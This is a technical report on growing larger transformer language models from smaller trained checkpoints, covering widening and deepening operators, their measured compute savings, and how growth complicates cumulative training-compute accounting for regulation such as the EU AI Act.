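# Growing Larger AI Models from Smaller Checkpoints: Methods, Compute Accounting and Lineage Records

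## Background: checkpoints, training compute and model growth

Model growth means building a larger neural network from a smaller trained one. A developer copies, pads or otherwise transforms the smaller network's trained weights to get the larger network's starting weights, which would usually be random, and then trains the larger network further. The idea goes back at least to Net2Net, a 2016 method for convolutional networks, and developers now apply it to large language models. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a family of models that grew from 1.78 billion parameters to about 119 billion through two intermediate models, all on single machines with eight graphics processors.

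Growing a model from a smaller checkpoint can save computation, but it also makes the total computation behind the model hard to determine, because some of it went into training the smaller model. Both effects depend on the networks' structure and on how people count training computation.

### The transformer

Most of the models in this report are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes them. An embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of d numbers. The vectors pass through L layers in sequence, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at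 the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. For a given position, the block takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, scales the results, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by another learned matrix. A block runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results.

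The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It computes g(xW_in)W_out, where W_in expands the vector x from length d to a greater length (4d in the standard design), g is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and W_out brings the vector back to length d. Each of the intermediate numbers is a neuron. Each neuron has one column of W_in and one row of W_out, and the block's output is the sum of the neurons' contributions.

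A normalization step precedes each block. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models, including Llama 2, use a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both methods compute their statistics over the whole vector, so adding entries can change the normalized values of the existing entries.

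Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it:

x_mid = x + Attention(norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(norm(x_mid))

This addition is the residual connection, and the running vector is often called the residual stream, a view that Ferrando and colleagues take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector that leaves the last layer is the original embedding plus the output of every block. This structure is convenient for growing a model because a block whose output is zero leaves the vector unchanged. Every layer also takes in and returns a vector of the same length, so a copy of one layer will fit anywhere in the sequence, although it may not do anything useful there.

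### Width, depth and parameter count

Width, d, is the length of the running vector. The term usually also covers the sizes inside each block that scale with d. Depth, L, is the number of layers. The parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers in all the matrices.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a formula that ties the three together. In the standard design, attention uses four matrices of d × d numbers in each layer, and the feed-forward block uses two matrices of d × 4d. That comes to 4d² + 8d², so the whole model has about

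N ≈ 12 × L × d²

parameters, leaving out the embeddings and some small terms. Doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion.

In those experiments, the split of parameters between width and depth had little effect on loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer model. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the result does not show that widening and deepening an existing model work equally well. Not everyone accepts the result as a general rule, either. Shravan cites a 2026 analysis by Fahim and Karim in which adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss.

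### Checkpoints and optimizer state

Training repeats one step many times. In each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, a backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training, often with the optimizer state.

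Some developers publish a long series of checkpoints from a single run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints for Pythia, an openly released model family, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. For OLMo 3, another open model, it uses checkpoints from three successive training stages, the first running to step 1,413,814. A developer could therefore grow a larger model from either the finished model or an intermediate checkpoint, so "the model" is an imprecise term for the parent.

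The optimizer state is the data an optimizer carries from one step to the next. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. With the settings in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), these averages cover only tens of steps. A full save holds three numbers for each parameter, while a weights-only file holds one. Public releases often leave out the optimizer state. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) treats weights without optimizer state as the realistic case for anyone growing a public model, though it also cites two 2026 papers whose growth methods require the optimizer state as well.

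### What training costs

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a simple count. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to find gradients both for the weights and for the vectors flowing between layers. That adds 4.

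As an example, the European Commission (2025) calculates in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The rule omits the computation that attention uses to compare positions with each other, which grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of this computation to the rest is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. In a model of width 4,096, it adds about 2% for passages of 1,024 tokens and about 17% for passages of 8,192. At 131,072 tokens, it would be more than double the rest. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, includes the term in its formula for this or a similar reason. The Commission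 gives a condition for ignoring the term, but a footnote in the annex compares the context length with the model's number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare it with the width. Practically any language model meets the condition in the footnote.

A second method, which doesn't require knowing the architecture, multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts that fraction at 30–50% for large runs. The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This gap is small compared with the differences between generations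 of models, which reach factors of ten.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation on that token. Epoch AI counts parameters this way. In the largest of Shravan's models, the router selects 12 of 460 experts, so about 5.9 billion of the 119 billion stored parameters (5%) are active. Using the stored total would overstate the compute per token by a factor of about 20. A developer can therefore multiply a model's stored size by adding experts while barely increasing the compute per training token.

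### What counts as growth

*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) defines model growth as using a trained smaller model's parameters to initialize a larger model's. Some researchers, including Mallik and colleagues, call it warmstarting. The smaller model is the parent, the larger one is the child, and a growth operator is the rule that turns the parent's weights into the child's. In *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (2023), the operator is a matrix, learned in a short round of training, that multiplies the parent's weights to produce the child's. Most operators are fixed rules rather than learned ones. An operator is function-preserving if the child gives the same outputs as the parent before any further training. Many operators are designed to be function-preserving, but Mallik and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary.

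Fine-tuning and pruning are also common ways to make one model from another, and are easy to confuse with growth. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, typically a smaller and more specialized set, without changing the model's shape. Parent and child have the same layers and matrices of the same dimensions, so anyone with both models can compare their weights one by one. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, such as neurons, heads or whole layers, to produce a smaller model whose remaining weights come directly from the parent.

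Distillation differs from all of these because no weights pass between the models. A student model trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, and it can have any architecture. Whether weights are copied separates distillation from growth better than direction, the criterion Shravan uses. Distillation usually runs from a large model to a small one, but a large student could also learn from a small teacher, and it would still start from randomly initialized weights. The distinction also affects compute accounting, because the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce weights for initialization but let developers leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher.

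In practice developers combine these operations. A developer might copy a model's layers, drop a few at the join, train the result on general text and then fine-tune it for conversation. The resulting child model is still a grown model, with some pruning and fine-tuning in its history.

It is unclear how often developers grow their largest models from smaller ones. Mallik and colleagues describe growth as largely absent from production pipelines. Shravan calls it an "open secret" that many laboratories practise and few document, and lists published cases from Qwen, NVIDIA and others. Those cases show that growth is used outside academic research. Shravan's evidence about the most secretive developers is much weaker. It relies on OpenAI's statement that it predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs, which a developer can do without reusing any of their weights.

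### The accounting problem

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The developer then enlarges it to 14 billion parameters and trains this larger model, the child, on another 200 billion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The child has a new shape, a new name and a training log that begins at step 0, so it looks like a new architecture at the start of a new run. But part of its ability comes from the earlier, larger run. The child's cumulative compute is its own training compute plus that of every model its weights came from. Applying the usual formula to the child's log gives only about a sixth of that total. Researchers grow models in order to reuse the earlier compute. *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, a paper on enlarging mixtures of experts, calls it a "sunk" cost. But a developer who enlarges a model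 may not know how much compute went into the original. Mallik and colleagues treat the parent's training compute as unknown, on the grounds that developers often release a checkpoint and nothing else.

### Why regulators and verifiers count compute

The missing five-sixths matters because regulators rely on training compute figures. The most visible example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for choosing compute. It roughly tracks capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when no model yet exists to test. Outsiders, including the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a threshold mainly affects the developers with the most money.

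Scaling laws are the basis for linking training compute to capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer allocates the compute well. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and that pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Loss is only an indirect measure of capability, though, and the link between compute and capability has weakened. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 1% of the pre-training compute for Meta's Llama 3 405B, while later training that greatly improved DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took around 20% of its budget. Epoch AI warns in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that a plain sum of all training compute could become a steadily worse guide as the share of later training grows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends the measure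 in its *Issue Brief* only as a useful proxy until better ones mature.

Growth makes it harder for verifiers to check the compute that developers declare. Chip records from the child's training run can confirm the child's own compute without providing any information about the parent, which another company may have trained years earlier in another country. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark results with its declared compute and investigating when the results are better than the compute would predict. This check could well flag a grown model whose developer declared only the final run, but it could also flag an honestly declared model with unusually good training data.

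## Making layers wider without changing the output

A child model benefits from its parent's compute only through the growth operator. The oldest operator for widening a network is Net2WiderNet, from *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015; conference version 2016), and it is simple enough to check by hand. It copies a hidden neuron with all its incoming weights, then divides the neuron's outgoing weights among the copies. The paper also gives a rule for adding layers, Net2DeeperNet.

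### Copying a neuron

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons with values 3 and 5, and the output neuron weights them by 2 and −1. The output is 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1.

We now copy the first neuron. The copy has the same incoming weights, so its value is also 3, and it will match the original on every other input. The hidden layer becomes (3, 5, 3). If both copies kept the outgoing weight of 2, the output would jump to 7. Net2WiderNet therefore halves that weight, so the outgoing weights are (1, −1, 1) and the output is 3 − 5 + 3 = 1 again.

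The general proof takes three lines. Let the parent's layer have n neurons with values h_k and outgoing weights v_k, so that the output is y = Σ_k v_k × h_k. The child has more than n neurons. A mapping g assigns a parent neuron g(j) to each child neuron j: the first n map to themselves, and each remaining one maps to a parent neuron picked at random. Let c_k be the number of child neurons that map to parent neuron k. Child neuron j takes the incoming weights of g(j), so its value is h_g(j), and its outgoing weight is v_g(j) / c_g(j). The child's output is then

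Σ_j (v_g(j) / c_g(j)) × h_g(j)

= Σ_k c_k × (v_k / c_k) × h_k

= Σ_k v_k × h_k = y

The second line groups the child's neurons by the parent neuron they came from. The proof holds for any nonlinear function because all copies of a neuron apply it to the same input, and the division happens afterwards, in the outgoing weights. Dividing the incoming weights instead would change the output for most nonlinear functions.

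In a deep network, most weight matrices sit between two widened layers, so the operator has to copy weights in each matrix to create the new outputs and divide weights to compensate for the duplicated inputs. The mapping has to be consistent across layers. If the operator copies neuron 7 in one layer, it has to divide the next layer's weights for neuron 7's output. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens worked out these rules by hand for Inception, a convolutional image classifier.

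To test the operator, they built an Inception network with fewer channels, leaving most layers with about 30% of their usual parameters. They trained it on ImageNet, a standard image collection, and then widened it to the usual size. The widened network learned faster than both a full-size network trained from random weights and one widened by adding random weights. Its final accuracy matched that of the network trained from random weights. They show learning curves but give no figure for the compute saved.

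### Carrying the copies through a transformer

A transformer has more places where the copies have to line up. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *bert2BERT*, extended the method to BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. The easiest version to follow is HyperCloning, which Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Smart*. HyperCloning copies whole vectors instead of selected neurons. When the width doubles, every vector x in the parent becomes [x, x] in the child, and each kind of matrix needs its own rule to keep it that way:

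- The embedding matrix grows only on its output side. The child stores each token's vector twice, end to end.
- Matrices inside the layers grow on both sides. The child's matrix is a two-by-two grid of blocks, each equal to W/2. Each half of the output is (W/2)x + (W/2)x = Wx, so the result is again two copies.
- The unembedding matrix grows only on its input side. It becomes two blocks of W/2 side by side, and the scores for the vocabulary are the same as the parent's.
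- Biases and position embeddings repeat without any division.

Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The first and third rules then conflict, because the first keeps the matrix's values at full size and the third halves them. The developer has to apply the factor of ½ elsewhere, for example in the last normalization step.

Attention can grow by adding heads or by enlarging each head. Doubling the number of heads means copying each one and halving the weights of the matrix that follows, as for any duplicated input. Doubling the size of each head turns the query into [q, q] and the key into [k, k], which doubles their dot product. Attention divides this product by the square root of the head size, which grows only by √2, so the scaled result is √2 times too large and softmax would concentrate the attention weights more than in the parent. Multiplying the query weights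 by 1/√2 restores the original values. In general the factor is √(d_S/d_D), where d_S and d_D are the head sizes of the parent and the child. All three model pairs that Samragh and colleagues trained doubled the number of heads and kept the head size the same, so their training results do not depend on this correction.

The residual connection adds another constraint, which matters when only part of the vector is copied. If entry 600 of the embedding is a copy of entry 7, then entry 600 of every block's output must also be a copy of entry 7 of that output. Otherwise the two entries of the running vector will differ after the first layer. The operator must therefore use the same mapping for the running vector in every layer, but it can use a different mapping for the neurons inside each feed-forward block.

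### Normalization

Normalization can change the output even when every matrix is correct, but cloning the whole vector prevents this. The vector (3, 5) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so layer normalization turns it into (−1, 1). The clone (3, 5, 3, 5) has the same mean and standard deviation, so it becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). Its root mean square, which RMSNorm uses, is also unchanged. This holds for any whole number of copies, because the sums and the number of entries grow by the same factor.

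Copying only some entries generally changes the statistics. The vector (3, 5, 3) has a mean of about 3.67 and a standard deviation of 0.94, and its root mean square falls from 4.12 to 3.79. Layer normalization turns it into roughly (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The statistics of another token's vector would change by a different amount, so no fixed adjustment of the weights can undo the error for every token.

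This matters in practice because developers often want a width that is not a multiple of the old one. *bert2BERT* widens from 512 to 768 despite the error. Chen, Yin and colleagues found that the loss on hidden words rose from 1.67 in the parent to 1.70 in the child before any further training. When they doubled the width from 384 to 768, the loss stayed at 1.89. A randomly initialized model of the same size starts at about 10.4, so an increase of 0.03 is tiny.

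*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) removes it by filling the new entries with the average of the old ones. In the example, (3, 5) becomes (3, 5, 4). The mean is still 4, and the new entry adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but that sum is now divided by three instead of two. The standard deviation is therefore multiplied by √(2/3), and normalization gives about (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying the learned scale by √(2/3) brings back (−1, 1, 0). The factor depends only on the two widths and not on the token, so the operator can build it into the child's weights. Going from a width of 512 to 768 requires the same factor.

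RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so plain zeros have the same effect there. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) uses zeros throughout and makes no copies. A new neuron may have any incoming weights, as long as its outgoing weights start at zero. In the first example, the hidden layer would become (3, 5, z) with outgoing weights (2, −1, 0), and the output would be 1 for any z.

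They apply this idea to six dimensions of a transformer, which a developer can combine freely: the inner size of the feed-forward block, the number of heads, the size of each head's values, the size of its queries and keys, the width of the running vector and the number of layers. Two of these need a scaling factor. Widening the running vector from h to ĥ requires multiplying the RMSNorm scale by √(h/ĥ), for the same reason as in *LEMON*. Enlarging the keys from k to k̂ requires multiplying the old key weights by √(k̂/k). This correction runs in the opposite direction to HyperCloning's because padding with zeros leaves the dot product unchanged while the divisor grows.

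### Identical copies stay identical

Exact copies of a neuron stay identical during training, so the child in the example has three hidden neurons but can compute only what two could. The two copies of the first neuron start with the same incoming weights, value and outgoing weight. The gradient for each copy's weights depends only on these quantities and on signals that both copies share, so the two gradients are equal. The optimizer therefore makes the same change to both copies, and they are still identical at the next step.

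Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that if the developer also rescales the learning rates, the widened model computes the same function at every later training step as the parent would have. For plain gradient descent on a network whose one hidden layer grows k times wider, the incoming weights need k times the old learning rate and the outgoing weights need 1/k of it. The theorem also covers Adam, attention and the usual normalization layers. With these learning rates, a model widened only by exact copying therefore takes more compute to train than the parent and computes the same function.

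In practice, however, Samragh and colleagues found that duplicated blocks of weights diverged during training in most layers. The cosine similarity between the blocks fell from 1, the value for blocks that point in the same direction. At the start, half of the singular values of the matrices they examined were zero, so the matrices used at most half of their capacity. After training, the singular values looked like those of a model trained from random weights.

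The two findings are compatible. The theorem assumes that the parent and the child undergo the same random events. Samragh and colleagues suggest that the copies separated because of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so may switch off one copy but not the other, though they did not isolate the cause. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens had already advised that exact copies are acceptable if training uses dropout or similar randomness, but that otherwise some noise needs to be added.

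### Separating the copies

Their own remedy is to add a small amount of random noise to every copy except the first. The child then only approximately matches the parent, and the developer has to choose how much noise to add.

*LEMON* avoids adding noise by dividing the outgoing weight unevenly. In the example, the two copies might get 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. The output is still exactly 3 × 1.5 − 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so the first copy gets a gradient three times as large as the second, and their incoming weights diverge. Wang and colleagues state that unequal shares are enough to separate the copies with commonly used nonlinear functions. The effect is probably weaker under Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so at first a gradient three times as large produces nearly the same step.

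Samragh and colleagues tried adding a random matrix η to one block and subtracting it from its neighbour, so the blocks become W/2 + η and W/2 − η. Both blocks receive the same x, so the noise cancels in the sum and this method also preserves the output exactly. Because η differs from weight to weight, the gradients of the two copies are no longer simple multiples of each other.

In tests on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, however, this noise added little to plain copying. Placing two full copies of W on the diagonal of the grid, with zeros elsewhere, is also exact, but it gave the smallest gain of the four methods tested. All four beat random initialization. Operators that produce the same outputs at step 0 can still differ in how well the child learns afterwards.

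The advanced version of *bert2BERT* makes the new neurons differ from the old ones from the start by filling them with weights from the next layer up, on the theory that neighbouring layers do similar work. The larger model therefore no longer reproduces the smaller model's output exactly. It begins with a higher loss than plain copying would give, but then learns faster.

Gesmundo and Maile's zero-padding never creates duplicate neurons if the new incoming weights are random, but it slightly delays the new neurons' training. A new neuron's incoming weights don't affect the output while its outgoing weights are zero, so they get no gradient on the first step. They start to change only after the outgoing weights become nonzero.

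A more recent option leaves the copied weights alone and changes the optimizer state. *SPARKLING* (2026) widens a model partway through training, keeping Adam's running averages for the original weights and setting those for the new weights to zero. A weight and its copy may receive the same gradient, but the optimizer combines it with different running averages and so takes different steps. In the paper's comparison, this reset worked better than duplicating the averages, and rescaling them to match the weights brought no further gain.

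### Measured savings

The papers differ in what they grew and how they measured the benefit. The savings in the table are relative to training the same large model from random weights.

| Method | Parent and child | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT, plain copying | BERT, 12 layers, width 512 to 768 | 30.4% |
| bert2BERT, weights from the next layer | same | 38.4% |
| bert2BERT, next-layer weights and two-stage training | same | 45.2% |
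| bert2BERT, weights from the next layer | GPT, 12 layers, width 512 to 768 | 47% |
| LEMON | Vision Transformer, 6 to 12 layers, width 384 or 512 to 768 | 56.7% |
| LEMON | BERT, 6 to 12 layers, width 384 to 768 | 25.5% |
| LEMON | BERT, 6 to 12 layers, width 512 to 768 | 33.2% |
| HyperCloning | OPT, Pythia and OLMo, width doubled | 2.2 to 4 times faster |
| Gesmundo and Maile | no training runs reported | none measured |

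The *bert2BERT* results are the most useful for judging the operator, because the first two rows change only the starting weights. Copying the parent's matrices and filling the rest at random saved 12.2%, while function-preserving copying saved 30.4%, so preserving the function accounts for more than half of the larger saving. The two-stage training in the third row is a separate technique that trains the lower layers in random groups before training the whole model. The savings also depended on the parent's size. When Chen, Yin and colleagues started from a parent with 6 layers and 35 million parameters instead of 12 layers and 54 million, the full method saved 23.9%, and copying with random filling saved nothing.

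*LEMON*'s figures combine the effects of three changes: a wider model, twice as many layers, and a learning rate that falls faster than usual. The 56.7% comes from training for 130 passes through the data instead of 300. In a separate test on Vision Transformers, which are transformers for images, Wang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same schedule, and *LEMON* still did better. In their main image experiments, both versions of *bert2BERT* did worse than training from scratch. That result is hard to reconcile with savings of 30% to 38% on BERT unless the benefit depends heavily on the architecture and the training recipe. A percentage from one of these papers may therefore not hold for a different model.

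The HyperCloning tests used larger models, with parents of 350 million to about 1 billion parameters and children of 1.3 to 2.9 billion. Samragh and colleagues measured how soon each child reached the final average accuracy of a randomly initialized model on ten benchmarks. Children initialized from better parents did better early on, but the differences narrowed with training. A child with 5.3 billion parameters also learned faster when initialized from a parent with 1.3 billion than from one with 350 million.

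All three sets of savings leave out the compute used to train the parent, which is large for OLMo. The parent had about 1 billion parameters and had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The child had 2.9 billion parameters and trained on about 250 billion tokens, which took about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The parent therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the cumulative compute. The randomly initialized model started without the parent's training, so part of HyperCloning's advantage comes from ten times as much training data. The saving is still real for someone who downloads the parent for free, as Samragh and colleagues did.

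### Whether the match needs to be exact

Function preservation is appealing because the child starts with everything the parent learned, but its outputs match the parent's only until training resumes. Wang and colleagues saw the accuracy of their widened image models drop early in training, as the learning rate rose, and a higher learning rate caused a larger drop. Lowering the maximum learning rate reduced the drop but made the final accuracy worse. Samragh and colleagues also saw an early drop, most clearly in OLMo, which recovered with further training.

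A model that starts with a higher loss can still need less compute to train. In *bert2BERT*, initializing with next-layer weights gives a higher starting loss than plain copying but saves more compute. Mallik and colleagues go further with an operator called shrink-zero-perturb, which pads the parent's matrices with zeros, multiplies the inherited weights by 0.4, and adds random noise to everything. They treat every part of the model the same way, including attention and normalization. The child's outputs initially differ from the parent's, but its loss returns to the parent's level within a few steps.

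Mallik and colleagues tested this on language models in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, widening them to as many as 1.2 billion parameters. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the widened models learned faster and reached a lower loss than models trained from scratch. They also did better than models widened with Net2Net in comparisons at up to 610 million parameters. The Net2Net models were ahead of those trained from scratch early on, but behind them by the end of the run. Mallik and colleagues attribute this to Net2Net's use of exact copies, which are hard to separate fully. The Net2Net matrices had a lower effective rank, meaning that their weights varied in fewer independent directions.

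These results look inconsistent with HyperCloning's speedups of 2.2 to 4 times, since HyperCloning also copies and divides. The baselines may explain part of the difference. Samragh and colleagues used the same learning rate for the cloned and the randomly initialized model, whereas Mallik and colleagues chose the settings for training from scratch more carefully, which makes their baseline harder to beat. The parent models also differed, as OLMo had been trained on over 2,000 tokens per parameter. However, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports diminishing returns from heavily trained parents, so training the parent for longer does not necessarily make growth more worthwhile.

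Exactness matters more when the goal is to teach the model something new without losing the parent's abilities. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) copies the neurons of the feed-forward blocks, adjusts the outgoing weights so that the output stays the same, then freezes the original parameters and trains only the new ones. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the new parameters amount to about 60% of the original number. The method matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks and maintained performance on the old ones.

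*SCALE* (2025) preserves the parent's computation throughout training. It divides each widened matrix into four blocks. One holds the parent's weights. Another, which would carry signals from the vector's new entries to its old ones, is set to zero and frozen. As long as the parent's block also stays fixed, the new entries never affect the old ones, and the original computation continues unchanged inside the larger model. The other two blocks can start with any values. In the paper's experiments, the model forgot more of the English it had learned before when the zero block was trainable.

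### Choosing the settings for the wider model

A widened model needs a learning rate and often a noise level, and trying many values at full size would use up the compute that growth was meant to save. Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for how the size of the initial weights and the learning rate should change with width. Under these rules, the best settings for a narrow network stay close to those for a wide one, so a developer can search on the narrow network and reuse the settings it finds.

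The original theory assumed that training starts from random weights. Ma and colleagues extend it to models whose width changes partway through training. They widen a much smaller parent by the same factor as the full-size parent, try many combinations of learning rate and noise on it, and use the best combination at full size. They scale the noise with width in the same way that μP scales random initial weights, so that the noise neither overwhelms the parent's weights nor becomes negligible as models get wider.

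They tested the procedure on a simple network for tabular data, a convolutional image classifier and a GPT-2 model. For GPT-2, they doubled the size of each of the 12 heads from 160 to 320. They first searched for the settings on a smaller model whose heads went from 16 to 32, and each search run used about 1/48 of the compute of a full-size run. In all three cases, the widened model learned faster and reached a lower training loss than a model of the same size trained from scratch. On held-out data, the widened image classifier did worse than the one trained from scratch, while the other two widened models still did better.

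Their theorem about identical copies implies that growing a model with zero noise is equivalent to continuing to train the parent, apart from any change in the learning rate. A search that includes zero noise therefore also tests whether growth is worth doing. The best noise level found was above zero in every experiment, even though adding noise raised the loss at the start. In a further check on GPT-2 models, with parents from 64 to 1,024 wide, the best learning rate and noise level stayed about the same as the width grew.

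Mallik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different operators. On small regression networks, settings transferred by the μP rules performed nearly as well as the best settings found by a dense search at full size. Reusing the parent's settings unchanged worked less well as the growth factor rose, for both shrink-zero-perturb and training from scratch, though Net2Net was less sensitive.

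The procedure of Ma and colleagues copies and rescales both the parent's weights and its optimizer state. This suits a developer who trained the parent, but anyone who has only the released weights would have to start with a fresh optimizer. The guarantee that zero noise reproduces the parent's continued training would then no longer apply.

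## Adding layers: identity blocks and copied blocks

Widening a model changes nearly every matrix in it, while adding a layer only requires the developer to choose weights for the new layer. Some weights make the layer pass its input through unchanged at first, so the child's output matches the parent's exactly. The developer can instead copy one of the parent's layers. Copying usually changes the output, but most of the documented releases use it.

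### Layers that start as the identity

Net2DeeperNet, the rule for adding layers in *Net2Net*, inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. The new layer also applies a nonlinear function φ, which the layer before it has already applied. The output therefore stays the same only if applying φ again changes nothing, so that φ(φ(v)) = φ(v). The rectified linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition. For example, it turns (3, −2) into (3, 0) and leaves (3, 0) unchanged. The logistic sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, fails the condition because it turns 2 into 0.88 and 0.88 into 0.71.

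If the new layer uses batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics from the current batch, the developer has to run training data through the network, measure the statistics and set the layer's scale and shift to cancel the normalization. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tested the rule on Inception, adding two new pairs of convolutional layers wherever its modules already had a pair. The deeper network reached good accuracy much faster than one of the same depth trained from random weights. The new layers needed no added noise because an identity layer does not duplicate any existing neuron.

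In a transformer, the residual connection removes the condition on φ, because a block that outputs zero leaves the running vector unchanged. The attention and feed-forward blocks each end with multiplication by an output matrix. If both matrices are zero, the whole layer is an identity, whatever its other weights are.

Such a layer can still learn. Let z be the values that reach the output matrix W_out, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass computes

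gradient for W_out = zᵀ × g

gradient for z = g × W_outᵀ

The first expression does not contain W_out, so it is generally nonzero even when W_out is zero. For a single neuron with z = 2 and g = 0.5, the gradient is 1, and one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to −0.1. The second expression is zero until W_out changes, so the weights before W_out start learning one step later, as in Gesmundo and Maile's zero-padding.

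Whether an added block can learn depends on which of its weights start at zero. An earlier recipe zeroed the learned scale of the normalization step, so the block received a vector of zeros. Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLaMA Pro* why this fails in Llama models. The feed-forward block in these models has two input matrices and multiplies their results together, SiLU(xW_1) × (xW_2), before applying the output matrix. When x is zero, both factors are zero. A small change in one factor leaves the product at zero, so no gradient reaches the normalization scale. The output matrix gets no gradient either, because its inputs are all zero. The feed-forward block would therefore keep outputting zero throughout training.

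### Training only the new blocks

Wu and colleagues used identity blocks to teach Llama 2 7B programming and mathematics while keeping its general abilities. They divided its 32 layers into eight groups of four, copied the top layer of each group, set the copy's two output matrices to zero and placed the copy on top of the group. The expanded model had 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. They then froze the original layers and trained the eight new ones on Python code and mathematical text, which took about 2,830 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 16 Nvidia H800 chips. They reported training on 80 billion tokens, but their step count, batch size and sequence length multiply to about 67 billion.

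Freezing four-fifths of the layers reduces training compute by only about 30%, from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4.2. The forward pass still runs through every layer, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass has to carry gradients through 90% of the layers to reach the lowest new block, which takes about 1.8 more. Only the computation of weight gradients shrinks much, from 2 FLOP to 0.4. Training on 80 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3% of the compute used to train Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens.

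The table compares the resulting model with its parent and with CodeLLaMA 7B, which Meta made by training all of Llama 2 7B's weights on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code.

| Model | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.1 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 46.9 | 78.6 |
| LLaMA Pro | 28.7 | 33.2 | 17.9 | 47.9 | 77.9 |
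| CodeLLaMA 7B | 33.5 | 41.4 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 60.8 |

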